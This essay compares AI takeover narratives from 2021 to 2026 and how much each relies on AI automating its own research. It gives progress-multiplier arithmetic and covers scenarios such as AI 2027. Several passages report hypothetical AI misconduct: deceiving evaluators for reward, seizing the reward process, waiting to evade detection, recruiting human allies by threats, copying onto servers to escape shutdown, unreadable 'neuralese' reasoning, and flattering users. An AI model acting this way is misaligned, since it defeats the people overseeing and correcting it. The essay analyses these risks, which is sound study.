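# How AI takeover narratives from 2021 to 2026 differ on the automation of AI research

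## The narratives and the questions to ask of them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control against the will of humans, suddenly or by stealth. Writers argued over the possibility in general terms for decades. From 2021 on, people who work on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, began to describe in detail how it could happen. They wrote essays, dated scenarios, short stories and arguments about competition and institutions. Some wrote about a seizure of power. Others wrote about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without the AI systems plotting together.

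Many of these writers give a large role to research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI research itself. AI research produces better AI, so a system that is good at research could help to build a better researcher, and the cycle might then run faster than people can respond to it. Twelve texts cover the range of views:

- Andrew Critch (March 2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*: short extinction stories with commentary.
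- Paul Christiano (April 2021), *Another (outer) alignment failure story*: an informal story, with notes on how it could vary.
- Daniel Kokotajlo (August 2021), *What 2026 looks like*: a future history, year by year.
- Gwern Branwen (March 2022), *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*: a short story with annotations.
- Holden Karnofsky (June 2022), *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*: a blog essay.
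- Ajeya Cotra (July 2022), *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*: a conditional argument, illustrated with a story.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner (June 2024), *Situational Awareness*: a series of essays that extrapolate trends.
- Jan Kulveit and colleagues (January 2025), *Gradual Disempowerment*: an academic paper with a structural argument.
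- Joshua Clymer (February 2025), *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*: a short story.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (April 2025), *AI 2027*: a dated scenario with two endings.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (September 2025), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: a book for general readers, part argument and part story.
- Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (July 2026), *AI 2040*: a dated scenario built around a policy proposal.

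These writers read one another's work. Christiano posted his story because Critch's reminded him of it. Cotra and Karnofsky both gave feedback on *AI 2027*, according to the *About Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs. On the same page, the project offers $2,500 for a good rival scenario and names Clymer's story as an example of the standard. Agreement among the texts is therefore weaker evidence than twelve separate judgements would be.

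### Forecasts, warnings, worst cases and recommendations

Most of the twelve narratives are not meant as predictions. Kokotajlo's two scenarios come closest to being forecasts. In 2021 he set out to write a history "as realistic (to me) as I can currently manage". He wrote 2022 first, then wrote 2023 taking 2022 as given, and continued year by year so that he would not steer the story towards an ending chosen in advance. He also expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with colleagues, keeps the period-by-period method. It says, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and adds that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation".

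Even so, the forecast is less definite than the title suggests. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. A long tail of possible later dates moves the median later without changing the most likely year.

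Aschenbrenner also makes a forecast, calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but he combines it with advocacy about security at AI companies and competition with China.

Christiano deliberately made the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) somewhat harder in his story than he expects, society more competent, and the outcome "worse than I expect". He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. Clymer presents his story as a worst case. Gwern labels his text fiction and hopes that it "may help stretch your imagination".

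Other writers make arguments with a limited scope. Karnofsky asks only whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried, not whether or why they would try. Cotra argues that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold: companies race ahead, current training methods scale up to very powerful systems, and safety efforts stay basic. She adopts the assumptions about racing and safety for the sake of discussion, without claiming that they are true, and calls her scenario "not my mainline picture". Critch wants to explain a problem before anyone has a solution to it. Kulveit and colleagues also wrote a warning, as did Yudkowsky and Soares, who use theirs to call for a halt to development.

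Larsen and colleagues call *AI 2040* "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The year in the title is the one to which they would like governments to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without action by the United States and China, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*. But they do regard the effects that follow once governments adopt the plan as predictions. A date in *AI 2040* can therefore be a wish or a forecast, depending on whether it falls before or after governments adopt the plan.

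### Three questions

The narratives differ on when research automation starts, how much it speeds up progress, and whether the plot centers on successor models, meaning new AI systems designed or trained largely by earlier ones.

Dates for the start of automated AI research can be compared only if they refer to the same threshold. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish a superhuman coder, which does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, from a superhuman AI researcher, which does every part of the research as well as the best human. Both also work faster than people and in many copies. One writer could expect the coder in 2027 and another the researcher in 2030 without disagreeing. Some texts give no dates. Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that Christiano's stories "don't give dates, or durations, or any numbers at all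 really". Such texts can be compared only by the order of events, for instance whether AI takes over research before or after it has spread through the rest of the economy.

How much research automation speeds up progress also affects how far anyone can trust a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider *AI 2027* much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because until then they could mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 the scenario's AI systems begin to speed up AI research enough that progress departs from those trends, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the pace they give for that year could be about five times too fast or too slow.

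One question to ask about successor models is whether humans would still lose control if research automation were removed from the story. Karnofsky's argument would mostly still hold, since he needs only a very large number of AI workers with roughly human skills. *AI 2027* would lose most of its plot, because each generation of AI in it helps to build the next.

### What AI research consists of

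An AI researcher chooses an experiment, writes the code, runs it and uses the results to choose the next one. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment selection, which covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and experiment implementation, which covers coding, running and monitoring. Selection depends on research taste, the skill of knowing which experiments are worth running and drawing the right lessons from them.

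They also describe a typical month at a leading company. Most of the computing power goes into one long training run for the next big model. Several teams share the rest, and each does perhaps one small training run a week, with even smaller test runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at a tiny scale move up to a small one, those that still work move up again, and a few end up in the big run. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments, so they are seldom idle and a team that codes faster does not find spare ones to use.

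Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate implementation before selection. AI has a great deal of code to learn from, and checking whether a program passes its tests is fairly easy. Checking whether a research idea was good is much harder, and training needs a check like this to reward the right behaviour. They concede that they could be wrong, since people have often misjudged which skills would be hard for machines.

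### The progress multiplier

AI improves because companies use more computing power to train and run models and because researchers find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computing power. "Algorithms" has a broad meaning here, much like "software" in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which includes the design of the neural network, training methods, data, and the scaffolding of other programs around the model. AI research done by AI mainly improves algorithms. A better algorithm can be used almost at once, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured.

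The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and colleagues give their fictional leading company a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, meaning it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

*Takeoff Forecast* has a stricter version, which compares two copies of the same company. One uses AI as it likes, while the other may not use any AI made after 2024 to speed up its algorithmic research. Neither may add much computing power. If the second copy needs N weeks to do what the first does in one week, the multiplier is N. The comparison counts everything that takes time, including waiting for experiments to finish.

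A multiplier is also a relative speed. If human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year, then at a multiplier of 100 it would halve every 3.65 days, until the available improvements began to run out.

It is easy to read a 10x multiplier as AI progress going ten times faster. It does not mean that, because the multiplier applies only to algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues put algorithms at about half of current AI progress. If that half runs ten times faster and the computing half carries on as before, the total is

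0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

so AI as a whole improves about five times faster.

Aschenbrenner's trend figures allow the same calculation in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or about one in total. With a multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress, algorithms would contribute five orders of magnitude a year and computing power still half of one, for a total of 5.5. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), he suggests that automated research could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year, which is a multiplier above 10.

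The share matters, and "half" depends on the bookkeeping. Aschenbrenner has a third source of progress, which he calls "unhobbling": changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out long tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues have only two boxes, and most unhobbling would have to go into the one for algorithms. That would raise the share above half. With *s* for the share and *m* for the multiplier, the overall speedup is *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*):

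| Progress multiplier | Overall speedup if algorithms supply half | Overall speedup if algorithms supply two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 25 | 13 | 17 |

The table assumes that computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead hold training compute fixed, so the second term is zero and a multiplier of 10 gives exactly 5 times today's overall pace.

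### Coding uplift and headcount

People often quote coding uplift and headcount as if they were the multiplier. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help. It is usually larger than the multiplier because coding is only part of research. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Headcount is the number of AI workers a company can run at once.

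A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in AI progress, as the estimates for the superhuman coder show. An AI system meets that definition if a company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. That is the labour of 900 top coders for every human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but they estimate only a fivefold speedup in algorithmic progress as a whole. They based the second figure on separate guesses about the ways in which fast, plentiful coding would help, and they admit that they do not know the true figure. According to the table above, a fivefold speedup in algorithmic progress would make AI progress overall 3 times faster.

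Karnofsky's essay argues from headcount. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The number of copies bears directly on his question, whether AI systems could overpower humanity, but it matters much less for the speed of research, since the copies would have to share the chips on which they run experiments. Aschenbrenner does use headcount to estimate the speed of research, starting from hundreds of millions of AGIs and arriving at a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He considers scarce computing power for experiments among the obstacles, but decides that none of them would clearly stop the acceleration.

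## Essays that argue from trend lines and numbers of copies

Karnofsky, Cotra and Aschenbrenner all expect that once a company has trained an AI that can do a skilled person's job at a computer, the company will run an enormous number of copies and put many of them to work on research. Karnofsky and Cotra use this to argue about AI takeover, while Aschenbrenner mainly concludes from it that the United States government will have to take charge of the technology.

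### From training compute to copies

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses this gap to estimate a population. He borrows his figures from an earlier report by Cotra on how much computing power a human-level AI would need. He assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ of them per second. The computing power that went into training could then run one copy for

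10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or roughly 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the staff of Google or Intel (more than 1,000 times as many) and with the world's working-age population (5% to 10% of it).

The result is a ratio, so an error in either input changes it by the same factor. Karnofsky assumes a running cost one tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. With the central estimate, the same training budget would pay for only 30 million copies. He says that using all of the report's central assumptions would raise his estimate of the number of copies, because they also make training more expensive.

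Aschenbrenner calculates a similar number differently in *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expects AI companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour. A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens (word fragments) from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could match the thinking of about 200 million people working day and night. He sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million people.

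The estimate depends on far more capable models costing about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo did. Aschenbrenner defends this assumption by pointing out that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than the much weaker GPT-3 did at its release. The figure of 100 tokens a minute is a rough guess. If an AI needed ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the 100 million would fall to 10 million, which is still tens of thousands of times the few hundred researchers at a leading company. Aschenbrenner says the exact numbers hardly matter.

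He also thinks companies could trade copies for speed. He cites an estimate by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that 125 copies can be replaced by a single copy running 25 times faster. This cuts total output to a fifth, but work that must be done in sequence finishes much sooner. With this trade, he imagines a million AI researchers thinking at about 100 times human speed.

### When an AI could do a researcher's job

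Only Aschenbrenner argues for a date. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), he counts orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. He counts 4.5 to 6 between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and expects another 3 to 6 in the four years to the end of 2027. His best guess is about 5, with two or three from larger clusters of chips and about two from better algorithms.

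He then puts GPT-2 roughly at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student, and argues that an equal jump should lead to something like an expert with a doctorate. To work as a remote employee, the AI would also need unhobbling so that it could absorb a company's documents as a new employee does, use a computer as people do, and keep working on a problem for weeks. He estimated that models in 2024 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the equivalent of a few minutes' thought, whereas several million would correspond to months.

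He expects AI to automate AI research early because the work does not need robots or laboratories, and because the people who build the models know this job better than any other. He also thinks many past breakthroughs were simple. The residual connection, for example, amounts to adding a layer's input back to its output.

The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest step. Growth in computing power and efficiency can be estimated from records, but the records don't show that five more orders of magnitude are enough to match a researcher. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison "difficult and flawed" and gives wide error bars. His main worry is data. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public archive of the internet holds only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. If companies found no way to make models learn more from less text, he writes, progress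 could stall well short of AGI.

Cotra asks instead how a company could train such an AI with techniques developers already used in 2022. Her fictional company, Magma, trains a single model, Alex, to do research and development from an ordinary computer. For simplicity, Cotra has Alex see images of the screen and produce keystrokes. Alex first learns to predict text and video, and then to imitate what people do at their computers. After that, it is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing well on tasks that include mathematics puzzles, games, programming and business advice. Human judgement plays a large part in the rewards. By the end, Alex can do whatever a scientist can do at a desk, including machine learning research.

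Cotra makes the simplifying assumption that science and technology are still moving at about today's pace when Magma deploys Alex, so research automation begins abruptly and from almost nothing. She finds it more plausible that Alex's weaker predecessors would already have automated parts of the work, but she doubts that this would make the situation much safer.

### A decade of progress in a year

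Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to deliver a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At his trend rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year a decade brings 5, so the progress multiplier is at least

5 ÷ 0.5 = 10

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a company using automated AI research would learn in one year to train the same model with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about a third in an ordinary year.

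He considers a tenfold speedup conservative because research effort would have grown about a million-fold. Those figures imply that speed grows only with the sixth root of effort. His estimate therefore already assumes steeply diminishing returns, and he and his critics disagree about whether returns could diminish even more steeply.

Cotra expects more than this. Deploying Alex would "pack decades of innovation into months", a speedup of more than 20 times if taken literally, across science and technology in general. Magma would run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex. They would design better chips, earn money to buy more of them, and do machine learning research to make themselves more capable and cheaper to run. All three kinds of work would lead to more or better copies, which would do still more research.

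Cotra's estimate rests partly on how fast each copy thinks. She estimates that just storing a model with as much information as the human brain would take about 1,000 A100 chips. Those chips could then use each stored number about 100 times as often per second as the brain uses a synapse. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Cotra does not discuss at length what might slow the copies down, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

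### What could slow the researchers down

Aschenbrenner thinks the most serious problem is a shortage of chips for experiments, but that AI researchers could still use the chips at least ten times more effectively than people do. Much research happens at small scale, and the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was trained on eight chips in a few days. He calculates that by the time AI automates research, a training cluster could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year. Each gain in efficiency would also reduce the computing power needed for later experiments.

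Automated AI researchers could also waste less compute. Colleagues at AI companies told Aschenbrenner that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. He also describes an intern whose supervisor kept turning down proposed experiments because he could already predict the results. An AI that had learned from millions of experiments might have much better intuition about which ones are worth running.

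Aschenbrenner says the best counterargument he has heard comes from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet a much smaller number of people inside the leading companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury thinks this is because academics lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that few of the academics were working on language models, that they did not know the companies' methods, and that automated AI researchers would have advantages no academic has. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but had not pulled far ahead.

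These replies make a tenfold gain plausible but don't establish it. The evidence is a handful of conversations, a rumour and his own judgement that the alternative is "hard to believe". If the true gain were threefold, his decade of progress would take more than three years.

The last part of the job may also be hard to automate. If AI does 70% of the work, people soon hold everything up with the remaining 30%. Aschenbrenner accepts this and offers a slower timetable:

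| Period | State of automation | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Early automated engineers, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027/28 | More than 90% of research automated | 3 times or more |
| 2028/29 | Full automation | 10 times or more, leading to superintelligence |

The tasks that are hardest to automate therefore push his forecast back by only a year or two. He thinks they may even help later on, because by the time an AI reaches human level at its worst skill, it will already be far better than people at its best ones, such as coding, and so better able to get by with limited computing power.

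Algorithmic improvement must also have some physical limit. Aschenbrenner rules out another 25 orders of magnitude, because that would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations. He thinks five may be possible, since the last decade produced that many and current methods are still crude. Llama 3 uses as much computing power to predict the word "and" as to answer a hard question, and people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need.

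The remaining objection is that ideas get harder to find, so the extra researchers might only keep progress at its old pace or cause a burst that soon dies out. Aschenbrenner answers with a rough calculation. Over four years at the trend rate, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient, while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If AI does the research, this gain allows 100 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the next hundredfold gain needs only ten times as many, so on these figures the process sustains itself.

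The calculation attributes all of the progress to researchers. But by Aschenbrenner's figures, the computing power behind leading models also grew about 100-fold in four years. If the number of chips for experiments grew at a similar rate, the added chips account for some of the progress, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would make less progress than the calculation suggests. Economists' models of research treat this question formally. Aschenbrenner also argues that even if the process did not sustain itself, a single million-fold increase in effort could produce several orders of magnitude of progress before it faded. He concedes that an overnight explosion is implausible.

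### How humans lose control

Karnofsky argues that AIs could take over if there were enough of them, even without fast research. In his scenario, they behave well while companies install them throughout the economy. Meanwhile they recruit human allies through payment, deception or threats, and acquire property where they can run servers safe from shutdown. From there they build up weapons or hack into other people's.

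In this account, AI research is a way to run more copies on the same hardware, adding to a population that is already large enough to be dangerous. He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could rent servers and copy itself.

Research automation matters much more in Cotra's story. Because human judgement helps set the rewards, Alex can sometimes get more reward by looking good than by being honest, for example by giving an answer its evaluators wrongly believe instead of a true one they reject. Safety training removes the bad behaviour that the evaluators can detect but leaves the incentive to deceive. Alex is also well placed to act on that incentive, because an AI that can automate machine learning research must understand how people train models like itself.

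While Magma keeps Alex in the laboratory, the damage is limited. After deployment, the copies' research moves so fast that the staff are like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually the copies can get more reward by seizing control of the reward process than by doing what people want. Cotra expects much the same if the copies have developed other goals, which they could pursue more freely without human control. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex may learn to wait until it is sure to succeed. Without the rapid research, Alex would still be deceptive, but people would have much longer to notice.

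Takeover is a smaller part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quotes his prediction that superintelligence will be America's "most important national defense project" and his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Much of his focus is on who will hold power, and he thinks whoever controls superintelligence could probably overthrow the US government. In *Superalignment* (2024), the chapter on controlling AI, he writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk" and that the technical problem is solvable.

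Aschenbrenner worries about having to solve alignment during the intelligence explosion. Within a year, the usual method of training models on human ratings would go from working well to failing, because people could no longer tell good work from bad. Mistakes that used to be embarrassing could be catastrophic. The final models would probably no longer reason in readable English, which would remove a useful way of catching deception. He thinks they might "conspire to cut out the humans, whether suddenly or gradually".

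He plans to use the first automated researchers to work on alignment too, and he admits that people would have to trust the AIs' reports about their own safety. If AI research is easier to automate than biology, the intelligence explosion could arrive without earlier warnings, such as a frightening incident with biological weapons caused by AI.

### Which of Aschenbrenner's predictions held

Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, compared the essay with the evidence in March 2026. A forum post from June, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), graded eight predictions. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, examined both the technical and the political forecasts, using evidence up to May. The first two relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for research and analysis, and the scorecard draws on Harris, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent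 reviews would be.

| Prediction in June 2024 | Outcome by mid-2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models overtake college graduates by 2025/26 | On track: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on a test of knowledge work | *Two year scorecard* |
| GPQA, a test of doctorate-level science, falls within one or two model generations | Held: the best score rose from about 60% to 94%, against about 80% for experts | Dubach |
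| Computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year | Roughly held, with wide scatter between models | *Two year scorecard* |
| Investment in AI accelerates sharply | Exceeded | Harris |
| AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Behind: at most $60 billion in March | Harris |
| Open-source models fade | Wrong: they were three to six months behind the leaders | *Two year scorecard* |
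| The US government tightens controls on chip exports | Reversed: it loosened them | Dubach |

Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would improve greatly by thinking longer before they answer. Within months, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to do so. His predictions have been much more accurate about technology than about politics. His failed prediction about open-source models weakens his case for national strategy in particular, because protecting American secrets achieves little if rivals can download a model nearly as good a few months later.

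The forecasts that held are mostly extensions of trends, and an intelligence explosion would be a break from them. The accurate forecasts therefore support his expectation of an automated researcher more than his expectation of a tenfold speedup. In June 2026 the scorecard listed AGI by 2027 as undecided, and Harris thought recent progress in software engineering had made it more credible than it had seemed six months earlier. The first stage of the slower timetable, a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times from automated engineers, falls in 2026/27.

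## Dated scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2021 to 2026

Aschenbrenner gives a speed for each stage of automation but says little about the events in between. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is an author of three dated scenarios that describe such events. Research automation hardly appears in the one he published in 2021. It drives the plot of *AI 2027*, and in *AI 2040* governments agree to hold it back.

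### The story that stopped at 2026

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Most of it concerns chatbots, propaganda and a contest over chips between the United States and China. In the scenario, AI systems help with AI research only at the margins. In 2023, people who worry about AI risk begin building a system to automate interpretability, the work of finding out what happens inside a neural network. By 2024 AI helps engineers design chips, with an effect that is "small but growing". In 2025 safety researchers still get almost no useful ideas from their models, and the one good idea that someone reports was probably luck.

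In this story, progress comes from people and money. Human experts design better "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's word for programs that split a task among many calls to a model, like today's teams of AI agents. By 2025, better training methods have cut the computing power needed to pre-train a giant model to a tenth of its 2020 level, and cheaper chips have cut the price of computing power to a tenth, so a model that would have cost $1 billion costs $10 million. Kokotajlo took these rates of improvement from Cotra's forecast and sped them up by about 50% in the near term. He credits none of the gain in training methods to AI assistants, so the progress multiplier stays close to 1 until the end of 2026.

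Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached a singularity, extinction or utopia. In a comment he added after the release of ChatGPT, he explained why he never did. In 2021 his median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI was about 2029, but his unfinished draft for 2027 had an AI takeover that year. He found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about, posted the finished years first and never went back. A takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI capability, also began in the 2027 draft, and he expected it to end in a singularity in 2028 or 2029. The takeover would therefore have come during the takeoff, whereas in *AI 2027* superintelligence arrives before the takeover.

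In the same comment, Kokotajlo challenged readers to name an ability that is crucial for speeding up AI research and that the AIs in his story's 2026 lack even in a weak form. He suspected that many people who expected AGI to take another 20 years had agreed with the story without noticing how close to the end it was. The dates depend on how long a weak ability takes to become a strong one, which the challenge did not address. He and his colleagues tried to estimate this for *AI 2027*.

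Kokotajlo's predictions for the published years held up well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected an AI to first beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but one did so in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda that he expected did not materialise. But the record covers only years in which AI does almost no AI research, so it is little evidence of how well he judges what happens once AI speeds up its own development.

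### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. The most important rival is the Chinese company DeepCent. In late 2025 OpenBrain decides to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research, because the company that automates the most of its own work can move fastest.

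| Date in the scenario | Leading system | Progress multiplier | Research at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI does short, well-defined coding tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AI does all the coding, and people choose the experiments |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | 10 | Only the best human researchers still help |
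| August 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | 25 | AIs dominate the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Each copy is a better AI researcher than any human |

Agent-1 is good at AI research partly because OpenBrain can train it on a large body of the company's own code. It knows almost every programming language but fails at simple tasks that take a long time. It is still useful to someone who manages it closely, because most working days consist of shorter tasks. By the end of 2026 its latest version doubles the pace of algorithmic progress.

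With its help, OpenBrain trains Agent-2. The training data includes a lot of text that AIs have written and filtered, and recordings of people working through long tasks, for which the company pays billions of dollars. OpenBrain keeps training the model indefinitely, updating it every day on data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists.

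In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help make two breakthroughs that lead to Agent-3. The first changes how the model reasons. Today's models reason by writing text to themselves, and each token holds only about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes its internal vectors back to its early layers. Each vector is made up of thousands of numbers and could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "neuralese" because people can't read it.

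The second breakthrough is a better form of iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain first uses a lot of computing power to get a better answer than the model would normally give, for example by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best result. It then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go this way. The method used to work only where a program could check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. By 2027 the models can also judge less clear-cut work, so OpenBrain can use the method to train many more skills.

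### Why 200,000 coders give only 4x

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses about 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. Kokotajlo and colleagues count this as 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, because several copies of Agent-3 act together as one coder. This equals the labour of 1.5 million top programmers. A footnote in the PDF edition gives about eight copies per coder, which would make 25,000 coders. The difference hardly affects the story, because by this point OpenBrain gains little from extra coders.

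If half of a project is coding, instant coding would at most double its speed. A 4x multiplier therefore requires plentiful coders to shorten the other work too, which they could do by catching bugs before an experiment starts or by building experiments that need fewer chips. Each additional coder helps less, because the most useful programs are written first.

The other limit is research taste, which Agent-3 is slow to acquire. People therefore still direct the research, and OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage the teams of AIs.

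The 4x figure is a guess, slightly below the fivefold speedup that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate for a superhuman coder in their supplement. Because the 4x speedup applies only to algorithms, *AI 2027* has overall AI progress going roughly twice as fast.

### What people still do in June 2027

Once coding is automated, OpenBrain uses the AI coders to build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 lacks. In one exercise, a thousand copies of Agent-3 get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and are scored on how impressive their joint results are. By June the multiplier has reached 10, and OpenBrain makes about a year's algorithmic progress each month.

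The company now runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and spends a quarter of its computing power on experiments. Most of the staff can no longer contribute, and some who don't realise this slow their AI teams down by interfering. The best researchers have stopped writing code, but the AIs still can't fully match their research taste and planning. Many of these researchers' suggestions are useless, though, because the AIs tested the same idea three weeks earlier and found that it didn't work. The researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of progress and work in shifts to keep up.

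Without this small group of people, research would slow by 50%, and the AIs alone would have a multiplier of about 5.

The move from 4x to 10x requires the AIs to learn a good deal of research taste in three months, though Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why taste is hard to train. This seems the least secure step in the sequence, and most of what follows depends on it. If each multiplier holds until the next one replaces it, then between January and August 2027 OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress as humans would make in roughly 63 months. Between September and December, at 50x, it makes another 200 months of progress by the same measure, about three quarters of the year's total.

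If the multiplier had stayed at 4 from March, the progress made between March and December would have taken more than five years. The company would have bought more chips in that time, so superintelligence might have come somewhat sooner, but still years after 2027.

### The approach to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-3 find ways for AI to learn with much less computing power, and the result is Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, so each does about a year of thinking every week. Algorithmic progress also goes 50 times faster, limited to that by a shortage of chips for experiments. The AIs are vastly better than the best human researcher by November and far better than the best people at every cognitive task by December.

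Faster research also reaches its limits sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a line of research that people would exhaust in 5 to 10 years. With a multiplier of 100, AIs would exhaust it in roughly 18 to 37 days. With a multiplier of 50, Agent-4 would take about twice as long, so OpenBrain soon needs a new kind of model, which by then only Agent-4 can design.

Competition from DeepCent adds pressure on OpenBrain to move quickly. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, and by August DeepCent's own AIs give it a multiplier of 10, against OpenBrain's 25. DeepCent is two months behind and has half of OpenBrain's computing power. It falls further behind over the following months, but OpenBrain's leaders keep citing it as a reason not to stop.

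### Who aligns the next model

OpenBrain's written specification, the Spec, sets out the goals and rules its models should follow. The company can train a model on the Spec, but it can't look inside the model to check what it has learned. It plans to make each model trustworthy enough to help align the next.

The safety team partly succeeds in aligning Agent-3. The model tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good, though it isn't plotting against the company. It passes honesty tests on machine learning questions where researchers know the answer, but it flatters people on other subjects. People need several days to check what it does in one day.

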